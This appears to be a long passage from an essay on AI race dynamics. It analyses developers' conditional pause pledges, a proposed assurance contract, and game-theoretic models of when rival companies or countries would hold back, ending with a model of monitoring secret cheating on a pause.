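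The five cases don't show that a unilateral pause would fail, either, because no company has yet tried the limited one that Irving proposes. Anthropic's delay comes closest, but its length depends on Anthropic's own safety progress, so a rival can't extend it by joining in or end it by refusing.

### The promises

Campaigners have tried to get company heads to commit in advance. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to promise publicly that the company would hold back if the other leading developers did. Protesters took a similar demand to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Between the two protests, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. His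 answer did not commit Google DeepMind to hold back without that universal agreement.

Anthropic made a more formal statement in June 2026, when it called for a way to coordinate a global pause. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other well-resourced developers in several countries verifiably did so under the same rules.

In September the heads of rival companies came closer to agreement than ever before. On the 11th, Siddiqui reported that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors, though a consensus might be hard to reach. Amodei published his first essay on pacing the next morning, and Berkowitz recorded the replies that day. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details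 needed work.

Altman also accepted that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But the endorsements gave no details that would let an outsider check them, such as how much development would slow, when the slowdown would start or how long it would last. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released Sol and Luna. This did not break a promise, because Altman had made no commitment that ruled out a release.

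Amodei's essay was mostly conditional. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to the evaluators, which Amodei describes as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. He proposed limiting the rate of progress through coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. He wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. A longer slowdown therefore requires China to take part, with checks that can show whether it is complying.

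David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the essay was a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season trick. Anthropic's delay 11 weeks later partly met his challenge, and it shows that the company could have taken a step of this size in September without anyone else's agreement.

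### Why everyone can end up waiting

These promises could all be sincere without leading anyone to pause. Suppose A promises to pause if B pauses, and B promises to pause if A pauses. Both companies keep their word if they both pause, but also if they both carry on, because then neither condition has been met. Neither promise requires a company to pause first, so each can fairly say that it is waiting for the other.

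This problem gets worse with more companies, because each can name a different set of rivals. Suppose A will pause only if B does, B only if A and C do, and C only if D, a Chinese developer, does. If D has promised nothing, none of the three pauses, even if A and B would have been willing to pause without D. The promises of 2026 look much like this. Anthropic's June statement covers several countries, and Hassabis was answering a question about every company and every country.

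The companies also haven't agreed on what would trigger a promise to match rivals. OpenAI suspended training in September but kept releasing models, while Anthropic will delay one training run and continue other research. Each could claim to have slowed down and deny that the other had. They also can't see one another's training runs, which a cap on development would have to limit, because only releases are public.

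*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers learn of the result and pause related work. The developers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and they resume work only when certain safety thresholds are met. In the simplest of the paper's four versions, the scheme is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

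This also settles that the developer whose model fails a test stops first. But a developer that expects a failed test to stop the whole industry has a reason to test less thoroughly or dispute the result. If the scheme is voluntary, the developer that fails still has to stop before it knows whether the others will.

### A contract that starts only when enough have signed

An assurance contract removes that last risk, because it binds nobody until enough parties have signed and then binds them all at once. Crowdfunding often works this way. Backers pay only if the project reaches its target, so early backers lose no money if it falls short.

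A minimal version for three developers, A, B and C, might read:

1. This contract takes effect seven days after A, B and C have all signed. If a signature is missing after 60 days, the offer lapses, and an independent trustee publishes who signed.
2. For 90 days after it takes effect, no party trains a model with more computation than the largest model any of them has finished. No party uses a model completed during this period for capability research. Safety research and the sale of existing models may continue.
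3. One team of outside evaluators works inside all three companies with the access of employees. Each week it reports whether each party is complying, is not complying or has left the team unable to tell.
4. A party that is not complying, or that leaves the team unable to tell for two weeks in a row, has seven days to put this right. Otherwise the other two may resume.
5. Each party gives the trustee a deposit when it signs. A party that breaks clause 2 forfeits its deposit to the other two. The trustee returns all other deposits when the contract ends or the offer lapses.
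6. The contract ends after 90 days unless all three renew it. It ends sooner if an outside developer releases a model that beats all of theirs on an agreed set of tests.

Three of the obstacles largely disappear. Clause 1 names the rivals and removes the need for a first mover, and clause 2 defines what counts as holding back. A's decision about whether to sign becomes very simple:

| | B and C both sign | B or C refuses |
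|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | All three hold back | All three carry on |
| **A refuses** | All three carry on | All three carry on |

A's signature changes the outcome only if the other two also sign. A should therefore sign if it prefers a mutual cap to a race, whatever it expects B and C to do. This holds in the assurance game and also in the prisoner's dilemma, where A would most like to advance alone. A can't do that by refusing to sign, because its refusal releases B and C as well.

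A lower threshold would undermine this. If two signatures were enough, C could refuse to sign, let A and B hold back, and advance alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer would then hope that the other two would sign without it. Requiring all three signatures prevents that but gives each developer a veto.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, each party would still gain by cheating once the contract was in force, and the deposit is there to prevent this. If cheating is worth $g$ to a developer and the evaluators would catch it with probability $q$, the deposit $D$ has to satisfy $qD > g$. A developer that stood to gain $3 billion and had a 60% chance of being caught would need to deposit more than $5 billion. If the chance were 10%, it would need to deposit more than $30 billion, so the contract depends heavily on how well the evaluators can detect cheating. The parties would also need to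 know that competition law allowed them to sign it.

China is harder to deal with because D isn't a party, and clause 6 lets the others stop holding back only once D has passed them. The cap's 90-day term protects them more. Amodei estimates that American models are usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the cap would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead, even if D kept advancing at full speed. A longer cap would need D's signature, and D would then have a veto too.

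The contract also can't make C want a cap. If C would rather race than have everyone hold back, it won't sign, and after 60 days the trustee will publish only the names of A and B. A and B would at least learn that C won't accept a cap on these terms, which they couldn't learn from its chief executive agreeing in public that the industry should slow down.

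## When is it in rivals' own interest to hold back?

Whether a developer prefers a mutual cap to a race depends on its beliefs about the danger, the prize and its rivals. Economists and others have built models of AI races to work out which of these beliefs matter most. The simplest models leave out hidden cheating, because the rivals in them either choose once or can see each other's moves.

In such models, once the danger passes a certain level, a developer will hold back if its rival does, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Above a second, higher level, the developer will hold back whatever its rival does, so neither side needs to trust the other.

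### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and the team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. When $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

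Suppose two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$ know nobody's capability, not even their own, and both choose a safety level of 50%. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it, since the winner's AI works half the time, so it gains 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team wants to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

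In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose $s = \mu/(en)$, or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster when $\mu$ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
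| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With $\mu = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

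More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. With $e = 1$, a team that is ahead by 0.8 chooses 80% safety, and one that is ahead by 0.1 chooses 10%. Learning about a rival can therefore make a developer more or less careful, depending on how close the rival turns out to be. In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how uncertainty about capabilities affects investment in safety in races between states. Roussel and colleagues cite their work, along with Armstrong's, for the finding that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are level.

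Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having more competitors is dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms are in a prisoner's dilemma and race even though they expect to be worse off if artificial general intelligence arrives.

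In Armstrong's model, teams can't choose to stop, and they never rate a disaster as worse than victory by a rival they hate. Later models drop both restrictions, which makes much more restraint possible.

### Matching a rival round by round

*To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into rounds. Safe developers spend effort on safety in each round and advance slowly, while unsafe ones skip this and advance faster but risk a setback of their own. The model is evolutionary, meaning that successful strategies spread as developers copy them. Skipping safety is likely to win when the goal is only a few rounds away, but a longer race leaves more time for a setback to occur.

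In a race with many rounds, a developer can also base its conduct on its rival's. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* includes a "Conditionally Safe" strategy alongside always-safe and always-unsafe ones. This strategy resembles a conditional commitment, except that the player can respond after every round.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which each safe round moves a player forward 1 step and each unsafe round 1.5 steps. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end takes the prize, and tied players share it. Hiding the end is important because if both players knew which round was the last, each could play unsafe in it without fearing retaliation. Expecting this, they would have no reason to be safe in the round before, and so on back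 to the start.

If a player starts safely and then copies its rival's previous move, a rival that is always unsafe gains a half-step lead in the first round and keeps it, so it takes the whole prize. On the experiment's numbers, this earns the rival about 118 points if there is no disaster, compared with 59 for each of two safe players. Matching therefore deters such a rival only if constant unsafe development carries more than a 50% chance of disaster. Mutual safety becomes better for both players at 13%, so between 13% and 50% both would gain from a mutual cap, but a promise to match isn't enough to secure it.

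A penalty could close that gap. At a 30% chance of disaster, being unsafe throughout is worth about 83 points against a player that matches, so a fine of 24 points or more would make safety the better choice. The Anh Han and colleagues, who built the 2019 model, later studied voluntary pledges with penalties only for developers that sign and then break them.

Participants in the experiment faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Their unsafe choices depended on their attitude to risk, but also on how they had started, what their opponent did and whether they feared falling behind. This suggests that developers may respond to falling slightly behind even when the danger is high enough to make restraint sensible.

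### How bad does a disaster have to be?

In a one-off choice, a developer can't reply to its rival, so it will hold back only if it fears the disaster enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives the simplest calculation. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it alone causes a disaster with probability $p$ and otherwise wins. Let $V$ be the value of winning and $D$ the size of the loss from a disaster. Building alone is then worth $(1-p)V - pD$, which is negative if

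$$p > \frac{V}{V+D}.$$

Above this probability, neither side wants to build if the other doesn't, and the game is an assurance game. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad losing would be doesn't affect the threshold, because a developer can't lose to a rival that isn't building. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, however, each side still builds if the other does, so fear of losing can keep a race going once it has started.

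Roussel and colleagues' model adds the size of each side's lead and the chance of winning from behind. Two states each choose to race or pause. The model has four main quantities:

- The capability gap $\Delta$ is the leader's advantage, and is 0 if the two are level.
- The winner's advantage $W$ runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 for winning safely and $1-W$ if its rival wins safely.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, $C$, falls on both states. It is measured against the value of a safe win, so if $C$ is 3, the disaster is three times as bad as winning is good.
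- Technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, makes the result depend less on who is ahead or who is racing.

A system built in a race is safe with probability $s$, which Roussel and colleagues set at 85%. A system built after a pause is always safe, but pausing makes a state less likely to win. Let $P$ be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let $B = (1-s)/\sigma$, which measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. If its rival pauses, a state will pause too when

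$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P) - 1.$$

If its rival races, a state will pause only when

$$C \geq \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P) - 1.$$

These formulas give the following thresholds for $C$. The winner takes everything ($W=1$) and uncertainty is low ($\sigma=0.1$) unless the table gives another value.

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
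| Level rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level rivals, more uncertainty ($\sigma=0.2$) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level rivals, smaller winner's advantage ($W=0.7$) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The leader, with a gap of 0.2 | Any cost | 1.4 |
| The follower, with a gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, the rivals are level. If both believe that losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, they race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other doesn't. Greater uncertainty favors restraint because racing then improves a state's chance of winning by less. Against a rival that pauses, racing raises a level state's chance from 50% to 82% when $\sigma$ is 0.1, but only to 68% when $\sigma$ is 0.2.

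A clear lead makes the follower harder to persuade to pause. With a gap of 0.2 and a cost between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though the follower races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and it is what critics of a unilateral cap fear. Above a cost of 3.6, both states pause without needing to trust each other, since the leader would pause in any case and the follower prefers to join it, whereas evenly matched rivals need trust until the cost reaches 8.9.

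The results depend heavily on how the model defines a pause. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. If both states pause, they lose nothing in total, because one of them still gets the full prize. The LessWrong post instead treats a pause as giving up superintelligence entirely. If a real pause removed only part of the risk, or delayed the prize for decades, the case for pausing would be weaker than Roussel and colleagues' thresholds suggest.

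### When rivals can see each other stop

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer everyone to pause but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that rivals who can see each other's moves can sometimes hold back without enforcement. In their model, two firms develop AI at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each sees at once if the other stops. The more advanced firm's development can set off a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good, but the risk disappears once both have stopped.

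Developing for another month raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but puts all of them at risk. Suppose the extra month would raise profits by 3%. If its rival isn't developing, the firm continues when the risk of disaster is 2% and stops when it is 4%. Once the risk is high enough for a firm to stop under this condition, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Either can therefore safely stop first, and in every equilibrium both have stopped by that point. The fear of stopping alone, which makes an assurance game fragile, disappears because a firm that stops first is exposed only for an instant.

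Competition can still push the frontier a long way before firms stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profits depend partly on its share of a contested market. With moderate competition for that share, the latest point at which the firms stop is about 3.4 times as far along as it would be with fixed shares.

Fudenberg and Koh's later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 to 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only when the frontier is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate $\beta$. If firms pace the frontier, meaning they advance at the same speed $g$ as safety research, they run no risk.

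If the risk is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, there are two cutoffs:

| Yearly risk from racing | What the firms may do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Race; permanent pacing by both isn't stable |
| Between the cutoffs | Race together or pace together |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pace together; a race that never slows isn't stable |

Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 6% and lowers its rival's by 4%, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The cutoffs are then 1% and 3% a year. Between those cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game, and both would prefer to pace. If a year at full speed lowered the rival's profits by 5% instead of 4%, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.5%, because each firm would gain less when both race. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs.

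The firms can sustain pacing with a conditional strategy that economists call a grim trigger. Both advance at the speed of safety research, and if either ever goes faster, both race from then on. The strategy works between the cutoffs because each firm's best reply to a racing rival is to race, which makes the threat believable. However, a single mistake would start a permanent race.

In a worked example, a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader joins in, the leader's discounted future profits are 0.340 times its current yearly profit, compared with 0.345 if it had raced all along. If the rival also slows to the speed of safety research when it catches up, the same payoffs give the leader 0.370. Slowing first is therefore worthwhile if the leader sees more than a 17% chance that its rival will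 join it. This is close to Irving's limited unilateral pause, and the leader loses little if the rival keeps racing, because it runs no risk while it waits and can resume at once.

Higher risk encourages restraint in both models only because restraint can remove it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped. Further development is then worthwhile to a firm only if its profits grow by more than $\lambda'/(r+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the present risk, $\lambda'$ is the rate at which further development increases it, and $r$ is the discount rate. Suppose $r$ is 5% and a year's development would add one percentage point to the yearly risk. If the present risk is 5%, profits must grow by more than 10% that year. If it is 45%, growth of just over 2% is enough. Firms that believe today's systems may already be fatal expect to lose less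 by adding to the risk, and may race harder.

### More companies and a larger prize

Gan's three companies race at a 75% risk of catastrophe. Each chooses once how much of its compute to spend on capability research, so rivals can't respond to a company that changes course later. Gan calculates a hurdle for each company, which is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total danger before the company accepts it. With $N$ companies, the hurdle is

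$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, $r$ at 0.25%, $\kappa$ at 7.5% and $\pi$ at one half, the hurdle is 8.25% a month. If a common rule bound all three, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because nobody could gain on anyone else and the companies would count all of the danger instead of a third each.

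A month of delay that cut the danger by 5% would be good for the industry, but each company would refuse it. The reduction needed for a company to accept the delay is 5.0% with two companies and 10.6% with four. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the danger would fall from 75% to 12%, even if each company still chose for itself. Gan finds that publishing every capability discovery immediately would remove the incentive to race, though it would also help foreign rivals.

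Requiring more safety research helps less than one might expect. If all three companies raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the danger falls only to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects it to make development somewhat safer without slowing the race.

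When Gan refits the model to a danger of 25%, the hurdle is only 1.7% a month, but a common rule would still cut the danger to 3.8%. So in this model, a lower estimate of the danger weakens the case for a cap but doesn't remove it.

### Which belief changes the game?

The models give very different answers to whether danger alone can stop a race.

| Model | When mutual restraint becomes stable | When holding back is best whatever the rival does |
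|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong post | Risk above 10%, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good | Only if disaster is certain |
| Roussel and colleagues, level rivals | Disaster at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good | Disaster at least 8.9 times as bad |
| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stopping | Risk exceeds the profit growth from further development | Never, against a rival that won't stop |
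| Fudenberg and Koh, variable speed | Risk above $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | A leader gains by slowing for a while if risk is above $(1-g)\alpha$ |
| Gan, three companies | Not at 25% or 75% risk, without a common rule | Not at 25% or 75% risk |

The papers disagree partly about how bad a disaster would be for the developer. Gan's companies lose only what they would otherwise have earned, so extinction is no worse for them than bankruptcy. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also care only about profits, but they can respond to each other, which is enough to make mutual restraint possible. Roussel and colleagues get their results by allowing a disaster to be many times worse than losing the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus instead on the value of winning, which they argue may be lower than the racers suppose. Either belief makes advancing alone less attractive, but a company concerned only with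 its shareholders is more likely to act on doubts about the value of winning.

Whether holding back can be a developer's best choice whatever its rival does depends mostly on another assumption, about whether its restraint makes the world safer while the rival continues. In the LessWrong post, only the first superintelligence matters, so a developer that stays out of a race gives up its chance of winning and leaves the danger unchanged. It therefore joins unless disaster is certain.

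Suppose instead that either side's system could cause a disaster, each with an independent probability $p$. Let winning be worth 1, losing $-1$ and a disaster $-9$. If its rival races, a developer that holds back has an expected payoff of $-1-8p$. If it races too, the chance of at least one disaster is $2p-p^2$, and otherwise it is equally likely to win or lose, so its expected payoff is $-9(2p-p^2)$. Holding back is better once $p$ is above 1/9. This one change of assumption lowers the threshold from certainty to about 11%, just above the 10% at which mutual restraint becomes stable. Developers may thus need very little trust in one another if they believe each extra dangerous system adds to the risk, but they need a great deal if they believe the first system determines the outcome.

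### When rivals disagree about the danger

Most of these models assume that both sides see the danger the same way, but real developers don't. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that different beliefs would affect when a pause is rational, but leave the question to later work. As a rough illustration using the numbers from the LessWrong post, suppose developer A puts the risk of disaster at 20% and developer B puts it at 2%, and both consider a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. A would hold back if B did. But B expects to gain 0.8 by building alone, so it builds whatever A does.

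A's response depends on whether its own system would add to the danger. If only the first superintelligence matters, A can expect $-1.8$ from racing and $-2.6$ from holding back, so it joins a race that it considers very dangerous. If either system could cause a disaster, A's expected payoff from racing falls to about $-3.2$ and it holds back, but B keeps racing. In both cases, the less worried developer decides whether there is a race.

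B's estimate therefore matters far more than A's. A would do more for a mutual cap by raising B's estimate from 2% to above 10% than by raising its own from 20% to 50%. Talking about the danger is unlikely to be enough. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, A is better off if B holds back, whether or not A plans to hold back too. A would give the same warning either way, so B can learn little from it. B would learn more from reproducible test results or a substantial sacrifice by A.

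Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10% or more, according to the LessWrong post, while Altman has called it "not zero" and Hassabis has called it probably non-negligible. We can't tell from these statements which game the companies are in, because the threshold depends on how much each leader values winning relative to avoiding disaster. A 10% risk is right at the threshold for someone who considers a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, but far below it for someone who weighs the two equally. A commenter on the post points out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will end ageing may put an extremely high value on building it soon.

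Developers may also be unsure what their rivals believe. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. A rival that is sane but thinks the danger is negligible would behave the same way. A firm needs little trust to stop first if it can see its rival's response immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, a 5% chance that the rival is reasonable is enough, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. That example assumes extreme danger, and if the risk is 40% lower, the required chance rises to about 13%.

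Firms need more trust in each other if they learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. In the same example with an average delay of two periods, firms always race if they think the chance that their rival is reasonable is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, two reasonable firms may stop if each expects the other to stop at the same moment, but neither will stop first.

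## Can a mutual cap hold when a rival could advance in secret?

A country that has agreed to a cap can secretly continue its research while its rival waits, and the rival may find out only after it has fallen behind. Simpler race models leave this case out, but Gan analyses it in the November 2026 paper that also calculates how long a halted leader stays ahead. In the paper's main example, two countries can keep an agreement for about a year and a half, even though their monitors would miss most secret advances.

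### The agreement game

The game has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. They consider a 36-month pause in which both would stop capability research and continue safety research. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to comply or advance in secret.

Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. It expects half of that control if both countries pause AI development or both advance it, so those outcomes are worth 3 before the adjustments below. A catastrophe destroys all of this value. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

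| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | $C$ = 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | $T$ = 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | $R$ = 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | $S$ = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, a mutual cap is a prisoner's dilemma. A country's payoff is higher if it advances than if it pauses, whether its rival pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or advances (1.0 versus 0.6).

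### How much monitoring is enough?

Let $m$ be the average number of times a month that monitors would discover a secret advance, and let $w$ be the response window, the number of months within which they must discover it for the other country to respond in time. The chance of a discovery within the window is $1-e^{-mw}$. If they discover it in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets the open-race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the other country also gets 1.0 by racing, but only 0.6 by waiting.

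Complying is at least as good as cheating when

$$C \geq e^{-mw}\,T + (1-e^{-mw})\,R.$$

Subtracting $R$ from both sides and taking logarithms gives the first test:

$$m \geq \frac{\xi}{w}, \qquad \xi = \ln\frac{T-R}{C-R} = \ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} \approx 0.383.$$

Here $\xi$ measures how tempting a secret advance is. With a 12-month window, $m$ must be at least 0.0319. At that minimum, monitors would take about 31 months on average to discover a secret advance and would have only about a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. This is enough because a cheater gains 0.7 if nobody finds out in time and loses 1.5 if somebody does, so a 68% chance of the gain balances a 32% chance of the loss.

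The second test is whether cooperation still beats an open race after accounting for the burden of monitoring. Monitoring at a rate of $m$ discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by $27m$. Before that loss, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than an open race, so neither will accept a rate above $1.5/27$, or about 0.0556. The minimum rate of 0.0319 lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, still well above the 1.0 from racing, so the agreement can start.

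Deterrence of this kind offers little protection against a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged the odds. Its secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would require about 0.19 discoveries a month and lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 by cheating too. If it complies instead, it gets 1.0 when it finds out in time and 0.6 when it doesn't, or about 0.73 on average. Monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the countries still need some trust. At the minimum level of monitoring they need complete trust, because even if the rival is certain to comply, complying only gives the same payoff as cheating. With 0.045 discoveries a month, a country would comply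 if it were at least 52% sure that its rival would, and each would keep a payoff of about 1.29. It may therefore make sense to buy more monitoring than the minimum needed for deterrence.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts in month 24 has 16 times as much compute as one that starts on the first day. Its own research runs four times as fast, since research speed rises with the square root of compute. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but the follower now needs only 5.74 months to close it, down from 12.

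That catch-up time is the leader's response window, less any time it needs to restart. As the window shrinks, monitors must work faster, which costs more:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
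| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter a secret advance, but both countries would prefer racing to a pause with that monitoring. The two tests meet at a window of $0.383/0.0556$, or 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. Because the catch-up time shrinks, a fixed detection standard wouldn't work. Monitors who always took ten months to find a secret advance would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

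The date moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
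| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer while leaving the other outcomes unchanged. In Gan's simulation, it reduces the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting, the countries will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

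If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold almost to the end. By month 31.8, the follower could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, so the game stops applying. A longer pause would be harder to sustain. The AI Futures Project wants one from 2035 to 2040, but in Gan's main example the agreement would fail in the second year.

### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs, the game's probabilities of catastrophe and the cost of monitoring, and there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control. The dates show how the parts of the problem relate to each other, but they don't predict how long a real treaty would last.

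The agreement can hold only if the danger is great enough to justify the cost of monitoring, but not so great that the threat of retaliation stops being believable. The paper's simulation of AI development puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 80%, compared with 40% in the game. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters a secret advance. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4. When Gan instead puts the risk of full-speed development at 25%, the threat is believable from the first day, but cooperation is worth so much less that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

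The game also assumes that the follower wins once it passes the frozen frontier. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out the whole 36 months still finishes first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains little from a secret advance and is much easier to deter. The game fits a situation where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it for a cyberattack.

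The leader could cheat too, and in the main example the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is enough for the leader to win, the agreement's last date falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4. A follower that expects only 45% of the control in an open race, instead of half, gains less from cooperating, and the agreement ends at month 10.8.

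Equal rivals have the hardest time:

| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Main example: the follower gets 81% of its progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| The follower gets 41% from diffusion and does more of its own research | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| The follower has the leader's compute, is six months behind and copies nothing | 4.4 | It can't start |
| Equal in everything; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
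| Equal in everything; a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | It can't start |

If the rivals are level and any lead is decisive, cheating gives a decisive lead at once, so no monitoring can deter it. Cheaper monitoring can make an agreement possible in some of the other cases. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, so the follower with as much compute as the leader could join.

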